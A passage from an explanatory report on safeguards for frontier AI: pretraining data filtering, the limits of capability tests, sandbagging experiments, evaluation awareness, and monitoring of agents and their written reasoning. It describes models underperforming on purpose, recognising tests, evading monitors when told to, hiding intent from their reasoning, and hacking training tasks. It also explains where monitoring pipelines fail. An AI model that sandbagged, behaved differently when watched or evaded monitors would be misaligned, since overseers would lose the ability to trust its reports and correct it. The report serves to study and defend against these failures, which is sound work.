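The model improved enormously at long tasks but only a little at answering hard academic questions. Writing an exploit is a long task because the model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about the flaw, test it, work out why the attempt failed and try again. Practice at ordinary programming improves all of these steps, so general training probably supplied much of the hacking skill that the filter was meant to remove.

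The comparison has important limits. Moonshot designed the test and ran it on its own models. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so we can't tell from the result what would happen if a developer removed security material from the beginning. A more aggressive filter might have had a larger effect, but it might also have made the model worse at programming. It's also unclear how much fine-tuning an outsider would need to recover the missing 9.5 points.

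Moonshot defends the release partly by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It doesn't want open models to extend what AI can do in hacking, and by its account K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that customers had been using for three months or more. The company adds that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. This defense is sensible, but it depends on the model staying behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks. The released Kimi model did about as well on them as an Anthropic model from June, a level no open model had reached before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

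### Facts and skills

Some facts come from particular experiments, such as which mutations appeared when a bird flu virus spread between laboratory mammals. A model can't easily deduce such a fact from general principles, and relatively few papers report it. If a filter removes those papers from the training data, along with the many pages that repeat their findings, the model probably won't know the fact.

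Skill at exploiting software has no such small set of sources. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters but copies in whatever a user types, without checking the length. A programmer who understands this bug knows that extra characters will overwrite other parts of the computer's memory. An attacker uses the same knowledge to choose extra characters that make the computer do something the attacker wants. A developer could delete every hacking tutorial, and the model would still learn most of this from textbooks, bug reports and debugging exercises, which it needs to become a competent programmer.

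Reinforcement learning makes skills even harder to withhold because the model can find answers nobody has written down, by trying thousands of approaches and keeping the ones that work. Developers can filter out exercises labelled as security tasks, but the model also learns habits of testing, diagnosing and persisting from exercises unrelated to security.

The same problem exists in other sciences. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that a system trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives, because both draw on the same competence. It advises readers to assume that all frontier models will eventually have enough knowledge and reasoning ability to help terrorists significantly unless guardrails prevent it.

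Dangerous biology is probably harder to keep out of a model than trivia but easier than hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental results, which are well suited to filtering. A model also can't easily make up for missing facts by trial and error on a computer. An agent can find out in seconds whether an exploit works, but testing a modified virus requires a laboratory and may take days. However, biology also involves skill, such as designing an experiment or working out why a cell culture died, and a model that is excellent at general biology may be able to fill some of the gaps by reasoning.

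Existing experiments don't show how often it could do so. WMDP-Bio mostly tests whether a model knows certain facts, and *Deep Ignorance* used models much weaker than frontier models. Kimi's result is a reason to doubt that filtering would keep a very capable model from helping with a whole biological project, but it isn't direct evidence that biological filtering fails. Researchers still don't know which kinds of ability filtering can reliably prevent.

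### Models that are narrow by design

A developer can also build a model for one subject and leave out everything else. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better at this than any person, but it can't write an email or break into a server. It doesn't need those abilities to predict protein shapes, so leaving them out doesn't make it any worse at its task. Companies can similarly use a small model for small jobs, since summarising a meeting doesn't require a system that could also run a month-long research project.

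A narrow model may still be dangerous within its own field, so its makers may filter its training data too. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. This is easier than filtering the web because genetic databases normally record which organism a sequence came from. It's less clear how durable the filtering is, since an attacker could try to fine-tune such a model on viral sequences from a public database. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in biological models, even though their developers preferred it to other safeguards.

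The larger difficulty is that narrow models can't replace general ones for most of what people want. A programming assistant is more useful if it also understands the business, reads the documentation and can discuss the design with a customer. Developers who compete on usefulness therefore have a strong incentive to build general systems, and the broader a system's abilities are, the harder it is to leave one out.

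### Once the weights are public

A company that keeps its model's weights private can compensate for a data filter that misses some dangerous material. It can block suspicious requests, monitor accounts and correct the model later. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, and the model's lack of dangerous knowledge is then one of the few limits that remain. Despite its weaknesses, filtering is more valuable for open models than for closed ones because it is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from them.

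Some alternatives to removing hazardous knowledge work only while the weights remain private. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving the knowledge in place and training the model to use it only after a special marker. The company's software inserts the marker only for approved users, in a place that a user's message can't reach, and the model refuses hazardous requests from everyone else. This avoids much of the damage that removal does to legitimate research. But someone who has downloaded the weights also controls the software and can insert the marker themselves.

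Removal also affects only the model it is applied to. Moonshot reported that an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the exploit tasks, more than the trimmed Kimi model. An attacker who wanted the greater ability could have downloaded DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot also had to train a version of Kimi without the cuts to measure their effect, so the company itself had access to the more capable version.

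Other developers have published much less about their filtering. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found similar statements from several companies, but none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that developers use safeguards unevenly, but without such details outsiders often can't tell how much this applies to filtering. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies had the resources to filter their data but were too secretive for anyone to know whether they did.

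## Can tests show what a model cannot do?

Developers run capability evaluations to check whether filtering the training data worked or, if they didn't filter it, to find out what the model learned. These tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model completes a dangerous task, it clearly has that ability. But a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools or stopped too early, or because it didn't try.

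### From a threat to a score

Evaluators usually start with a threat model, which describes how somebody might cause serious harm and which steps would be hard for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment that build on this. The quickest compares a new model with an older one on standard sets of questions. If the new model does consistently worse in biology than one the developer has already released safely, it probably adds little risk. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that attackers tend to lack, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe imitation of a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluators compare how many in each group succeed.

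Developers publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four bottleneck tests of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI based the tests' thresholds on the scores of human experts.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
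| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra is trained to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes in the last column. In the third test, this moved Astra from well below the threshold to above it. With three of the four scores above the threshold, OpenAI treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

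This correction works because a refusal is easy to see. But a wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the answer, misread the question or answered badly on purpose.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If a model breaks into a test server, the test has established a lower bound on its hacking ability, since the model can do at least that much. To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs an upper bound, a level that the model's ability doesn't exceed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of a model's behaviour can establish lower bounds but not upper bounds.

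A model's test score can fall far below what the model is able to do. In a public test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws in which overlong input overwrites other parts of memory. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt, and all of them with several attempts.

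Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether testers have found everything a model can do. A model might have most of the skills for a dangerous task and pick up the rest from material in its prompt. Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of, and a system that learned from far more text than any person could read may find a way to cause harm that didn't occur to them.

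How serious this is depends on the threat. To assess misuse by people, evaluators only need to draw out more of a model's abilities than attackers can, not all of them. Evaluators often have advantages, such as a version of the model without refusal training, but they lose those advantages if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. A government's hackers might also be better than the evaluators at drawing out abilities. The problem is worse if a model acts against its developer's wishes, because it could use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

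Even a lower bound applies only to the task in the test. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar ones, but we can't infer from this how well it would attack a company's network.

### Sixty failures in a row

If a model fails the same task 60 times, an evaluator can calculate a limit on its success rate. Let p be the chance of success on each try, and suppose the tries are independent. The chance of 60 straight failures is then (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. A higher success rate would make such a bad run very unlikely, so the 95% upper limit is about 5% per try. (Dividing three by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer.)

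This is a fairly weak limit. If the true success rate is 0.1%, 60 tries would produce no success 94% of the time. But in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

A thousand tries is realistic for exploits, which a script can check overnight, but much less so in biology, where each check may need a laboratory. Evaluators have a similar problem, because bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, which is expensive if each try takes an agent hours.

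The calculation also assumes that the model tried and was well equipped, and repeating the test can't help if either assumption is false. If the model had poor tools, 60 failures put a limit only on its success rate with those tools. If it recognised the test and failed on purpose, it could have failed 6,000 times just as easily, and the 5% limit would not apply to what it could do elsewhere.

### Getting the best out of a model

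Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Evaluators can write better prompts, add tools or use more computing power while the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Evaluators find it hard to know when to stop, because an attacker with more money, or with cheaper computing a year later, can always go further. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes its test results as a lower bound that longer runs or different scaffolding might exceed.

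The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that evaluators can train the model to do the task. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the gold standard for showing that a model can't do something. Training changes the model directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone finding the right prompt. If the model still fails after training on good examples, it very likely can't do the task, at least by the methods in those examples.

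Barnett and Thiergart respond that evaluators can't train a model on examples they don't have. People can demonstrate known hacking techniques, but not ones that nobody has discovered. Evaluators could use reinforcement learning instead, which only requires a way to score the results. But Clymer and colleagues consider a failure under that method weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, and the training has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

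So fine-tuning narrows the gap considerably where humans know how to do the task, but less where a model may be better than its testers. The second case is already a concern in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Failing on purpose

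Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran to see whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of the models further.

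The second team classified one of the five correctly. It missed Cedar and accused all three honest models. Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Yew, one of the honest models, was a small public model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so the evaluators expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its ordinary failures suspicious. An automated transcript reader also flagged Baobab, another honest model, partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to half.

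In a second round, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution to a task from the test. Cedar's scores jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging, but the team classified only two of the five models correctly. The team had no time to try the method on the test where Oak was weak, and later analysis found that it raised Oak's score there by 35 percentage points. Baobab also gained 10 points on one test, so a jump didn't prove sandbagging.

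False alarms like this matter less if the developer wants to measure how well the model can do, whatever held it back before. But training can also teach a model something new. Oak gained far more points from training than the 13 its password restored. Honest models learned to win nearly every game of tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

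A larger difficulty is that evaluators needed a correct solution from the same test to reliably expose a model that sandbagged selectively. Training on other tasks wasn't reliable, and perhaps nobody has a correct solution to the most dangerous tasks.

Later research suggests a partial solution. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjusted part of a model's internal activity towards its level during honest answers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance. An adjustment derived from school science questions also recovered hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding. However, the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, which a real evaluator may not know. *Eliciting sandbagged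 LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off selected parts of the network also raised sandbagged scores and left honest performance almost unchanged.

In the auditing game and in Le and colleagues' study, researchers caused the sandbagging themselves. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals. But the models in the auditing game did not need to reason about how to sandbag, and a model that does need to may reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning.

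It is not clear whether frontier models sandbag without instructions. Anthropic found no instances when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1, which is mildly reassuring, but monitoring can miss sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being noticed, and concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it ever did this covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but doesn't show that it does so without instructions.

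### Recognising a test

A model that wanted to hide an ability only from its testers would have to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real users. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real session. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family.

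Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, so their result doesn't show how often models think about this unprompted. To measure that, evaluators search a model's reasoning text for remarks about being in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw little of the deception and sabotage it was looking for. But because Astra remarked on being tested so often and the testing period was short, Apollo didn't consider this substantial evidence about how Astra would normally behave.

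These rates vary a lot between tests. When OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work by its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that the rates in system cards may be unreliable.

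A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found such remarks had little effect. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

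Evaluation awareness is a greater problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, but it can't break into a test server just by knowing that the server is part of a test. Passing a capability test is therefore good evidence of ability, unless the model cheated, for example by finding the answer key. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test can choose to fail it.

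### Safe because incapable

For years, developers could justify releasing a model by pointing out that it was too weak to do much harm. Clymer and colleagues call this the inability argument, one kind of safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In their version, people acting as attackers first list the ways an unrestricted system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. They then design simpler tasks that any such plan would require. If the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, it presumably can't carry out the plans.

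The developer also has to show that fine-tuning draws out the model's ability, that the model won't become more capable while in use, and that the testers are about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. The last is particularly hard to show because users will keep inventing new scaffolding after release.

When a model is far from dangerous, small errors in these assumptions don't matter much. If it can't answer basic biology questions after training on them, evaluators don't need a precise upper bound on its abilities to conclude that it won't design a pathogen. The argument gets weaker as the model approaches the danger level, and Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would then shift to control arguments, which hold that even if the system could cause harm, the measures around it would prevent this.

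Around the beginning of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies ways to control untrustworthy AI, expected inability arguments to fail within a year. Lawrence Chan, then at the evaluation group METR, said the industry was "not at all" ready to replace them.

One reason was saturation, where models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer distinguishes them. Researchers released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in 2023 to challenge AI systems, and models matched human experts within a year. In July 2024 others released LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research. By September an OpenAI model had scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% experts scored with internet access.

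AI systems have also saturated hacking tests. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered these benchmarks useless. Even so, Slater thought that researchers were still far from measuring whether a system could do something dangerous in a real environment. When models saturate a test, developers can no longer cite failures on it as evidence of safety, but a perfect score on an easy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

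### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, since a model that can answer questions about viruses may not be able to help a novice grow one.

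A better test is to put people in a laboratory, give some of them access to the model and see who completes the work. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so even a clear negative result would apply to an older model.

Anthropic added stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. A test result that worries cautious people may not convince someone with a reason to continue.

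By September 2026, OpenAI no longer claimed that its models lacked dangerous cybersecurity skills. It rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and relied on safeguards instead. In biology, it no longer argued that its models couldn't help novices, but it still argued that they couldn't help with more advanced threats. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests of skills that might help an expert create a new kind of biological threat. On one, which required predicting how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

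These thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI set three of them using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, among other evidence, and says it expects to revise its methods. The inability argument is therefore still used for more serious threats, where fewer people know which scores would indicate danger.

### Days instead of weeks

Good elicitation takes time, and outside testers have been getting less of it. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days to study a model before release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning text on only two of them. AISI also noted that limited time had reduced the depth of some of its work on Astra.

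Harder tests are also expensive to build. An AI company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a version of a popular hacking test in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the firm, said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid against other buyers. Longer tests also need more computing power.

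Outside testers depend on the companies for access to unreleased models. Chan told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he thinks this leads to the short deadlines and limited access. When testers can do less testing, their failure to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that outside testing should start during training, because a capable model could cause harm long before release. A week before the Axios report, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

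### What tests still do well

A test can be useful without establishing an upper bound on what a model can do. When a model does something dangerous in a test, the developer learns that the model needs protections at least strong enough for that ability. OpenAI added stricter isolation and wider monitoring inside the company after it determined that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

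Tests can also give early warning if simpler abilities appear before dangerous ones. For example, if a model can exploit easy flaws this year, its successor may well exploit difficult ones next year. Barnett and Thiergart caution that nothing guarantees this order. The dangerous ability might follow the simple one before the next test, or a single advance might produce both at once. Frequent testing is worthwhile for the early warning it can give, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that the next model will be safe.

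Comparisons between models are often more dependable than claims about absolute limits, because some weaknesses in a test affect both scores if evaluators give the models the same tools, prompts and number of attempts. A model that does much worse than one already in public use probably doesn't add much danger. This conclusion also assumes that the older model was safe, and the comparison can mislead if one model refuses more often or needs different scaffolding to perform well.

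Finally, test results give people outside the company something specific to check. They can dispute a threshold, repeat a public test or ask why the developer ignored a high score. Taylor and colleagues published the models from their auditing game so that others could try to identify which ones were sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system, which regulators would review alongside the developer's safety case. Those experts would have the job, and ideally the funding, to look for abilities that the developer's tests had missed.

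## Can monitoring hold a capable system back?

When tests can no longer show that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, its developer has to rely more on watching what the model does. Monitoring can hold a capable agent back, but only if it covers the agent's work, identifies the harmful step and leads to a response in time. In 2026 OpenAI extended monitoring to much more of its own use of AI, but that year it also released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor, partly because its written reasoning revealed less.

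### Record, flag, review, stop

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to clear out some old files, and the agent starts deleting backups that the company still needs. Four things have to happen for monitoring to save the backups. Software has to record the agent's commands. A monitor, usually another AI model, has to flag the deletions as suspicious. A person or a second program has to review the flag and decide it's serious. Then someone has to stop the agent while some backups remain.

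Some harmful actions get past each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software records 95% of harmful actions, the monitor flags 95% of those, reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged ones, and the company stops 80% of those in time. Together, the steps prevent 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, of the harmful actions. A developer that published only the monitor's 95% would make monitoring look much more effective than it is.

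How much harm a monitor can prevent depends heavily on when it runs. If it checks actions in advance, each command the agent proposes runs only after the monitor approves it. This can prevent harm completely, but it delays every action, and the monitor has to assess each command without seeing the ones that follow. If it reviews actions afterwards, it can read the whole session, which helps when each step looks harmless on its own. But it can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. The company can still change the password, restore files from a copy or withdraw the model, so late review does more to limit further harm than to reverse the harm it finds.

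OpenAI began by reviewing its internal coding agents' sessions after they had ended. The system it described in March read each session, including the agent's reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). By September, OpenAI had a system for GPT-6 Astra that pages staff who can stop the work. This is fast enough to stop a task that goes wrong over several hours, but not a single command that finishes in a second.

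### Ten thousand false alarms

Harmful actions are rare, so they are hard to find even with an accurate monitor. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 95 true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones (9,999,900 × 0.001), so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

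At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for over 100 people. The reviewers would spend nearly all their time on false alarms, so they might well become careless. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 100,000 and still catch 95% of the harmful ones.

The obvious remedy is to have a second AI system read the alerts first. Suppose this reviewer passes on 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones:

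| Each day | Monitor alone | Monitor and AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that reach a person | 95 | about 86 |
| False alarms that reach a person | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Harmful actions that reach nobody | 5 | about 14 |
| Time for people to review the alerts | about 840 hours | about 15 hours |

Two people could now do the job, but nearly three times as many harmful actions get past. The assumed 99% is also generous, because the reviewer only sees cases that the first monitor flagged as suspicious, which are harder than average, and because two similar models may make the same mistakes. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who called the AI tools that investigators used on agents' records after one incident in 2026 "super, super unreliable".

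Having the model retry flagged actions can reduce the need for human review. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where retrying takes few resources. In the example above, the company could automatically reject all 10,095 flagged actions and ask for a different next step, which would repeat about 0.1% of the work. If the agent keeps proposing the same action, the alert can go to a person.

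It also helps to judge whole tasks instead of single actions. If a harmful plan takes ten steps and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of detecting each one, it will detect at least one 97% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, since whatever disguises the first step may disguise the rest, but longer plans still give a monitor more chances to detect them.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers of this kind. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Next come an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, and people respond at the end. This lets the company check a great deal of activity using few resources and save more intensive review for the cases that need it.

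### Why written reasoning helps

An agent that copies a folder may be backing it up or stealing it, and the command looks the same either way. Chain-of-thought monitoring tries to tell the difference by reading what the model wrote while deciding what to do. Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that this was an unusual but fragile opportunity for safety.

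Part of their argument comes from the design of the transformer, which nearly all frontier models use. A transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can't return to a lower one unless the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. The model can therefore take only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing, so a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last has to go through the text.

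This makes written reasoning necessary for sufficiently hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms would involve such tasks, because an agent would have to plan ahead to sabotage a project unnoticed. They distinguish this necessity from models' tendency to think out loud even on easier tasks. That tendency is also useful, but a model could lose it without becoming less capable.

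People also have to be able to understand the text. So far they mostly can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary sense. Training also usually rewards reasoning models for the final answer, which puts little direct pressure on them to make the reasoning look good. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack", and one that was deceived by a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to.

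An incriminating passage is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of safety, because a model working on a hard task must write down some of its reasoning but may leave out the part that matters. Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of safety and note that some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with important systems.

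*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before basing a safety argument on this kind of monitoring. The model's reasoning would have to stay readable, or another model would have to translate it reliably. The developer would also need to know which dangerous things the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and show that these can't cause a catastrophe, even in combination. Showing this would require capability tests, which give only weak upper bounds on what a model can do.

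### How the reasoning could become useless

If a developer tries to remove a model's bad intentions by penalising suspicious passages in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out those passages but keep the behaviour. Even rewards unrelated to safety, such as a reward for shorter reasoning, can make the written reasoning a less accurate guide to how the model reaches its decisions.

The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may affect its reasoning too. A developer might also use a monitor to find and fix flaws in its training tasks, and after several rounds the remaining flaws would be those the monitor missed. Korbak and colleagues hesitate to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because embarrassing passages would give companies a reason to clean it up.

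They don't want an absolute ban on training the reasoning, since some forms of training might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify the loss of visibility. This seems right in principle, but the trade is hard to judge because losing visibility makes it harder to find out whether the behaviour really improved.

Two other changes could weaken monitoring even if no one trains a model against a monitor. Reinforcement learning relies much less on human writing than earlier training did, so a model's reasoning may drift away from readable English as developers use more reinforcement learning. Researchers are also developing designs that let a model take more steps internally before it writes anything. With these designs, the argument from the transformer's limits applies to fewer tasks, and a model that reasons entirely in this way might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

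*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides the failures of reasoning monitors into three types. The reasoning text may lack the information needed to predict what the model will do, it may present that information in a form that's hard to understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. A better monitor can fix misreadings and perhaps make sense of text that's hard to understand, but it can't recover information that the text doesn't contain.

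*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training aimed directly at making a model's reasoning more informative succeeded, even in models whose reasoning had already become less informative. It's still unclear whether the gains would last through further training or hold up in a model that was trying to avoid detection. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found a simpler way to help the monitor, which is to ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning behind its answers.

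Researchers can also track the problem over time. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate the legibility and coverage of the reasoning. These ratings are easy to produce, but a complete and readable explanation can still be false, so they are only a partial test of whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its decision.

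### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures monitorability more directly, by checking how often a monitor catches a model in staged situations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the company's results, describes three versions of the test. In the first, the monitor sees the inputs and the model's reasoning. In the second, it sees the inputs, the model's actions and their results, but not the reasoning. In the third, a full-context monitor sees all of these. Comparing the three versions shows how much of a monitor's success comes from the reasoning and how much from the actions.

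Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reports a substantial decrease in monitorability, and even the full-context monitor did significantly worse on Astra at most output lengths. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. Transformer describes a test in which researchers told models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra succeeded.

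When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage and avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. As in the sandbagging experiment, Astra was following instructions. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the distinction Korbak and colleagues drew between a model's tendency to think out loud and its need to do so on hard tasks. The tendency seems to have weakened, but hard tasks still require models to write out much of their reasoning. As models improve, more tasks will become easy enough to do without this.

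OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct. This would be more reassuring if the two models were equally easy to monitor, because fewer flags can mean either that a model misbehaves less or that monitors notice less of its misbehavior.

The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI attributes little or none of it to recurrent depth, a technique that passes information through some of a model's layers repeatedly so that the model does more computation before writing. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* expresses doubt about this. The cause matters because a training mistake would be easier to correct than a design that makes the model more capable. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the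 trend and that the company had no good substitute for reasoning monitors.

The activation probes in OpenAI's first layer are the most natural candidate for detecting misconduct that a model's text doesn't reveal. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* explains that the relevant information is already in a model's internal activity before the model writes a word or uses a tool, and that OpenAI's probes check this activity at every token. However, developers generally have to train a probe on examples of what it should detect, and it may miss kinds of misconduct that the examples didn't include. OpenAI says it needs ways of auditing models that go beyond the written reasoning.

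### A guard weaker than the agent

Most monitors are weaker or cheaper than the agents they monitor, and for the most capable agents there may be no stronger model to use. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how much this gap in capability affects oversight. They had language models play four games in which one model, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and another, the Guard, tries to stop it.

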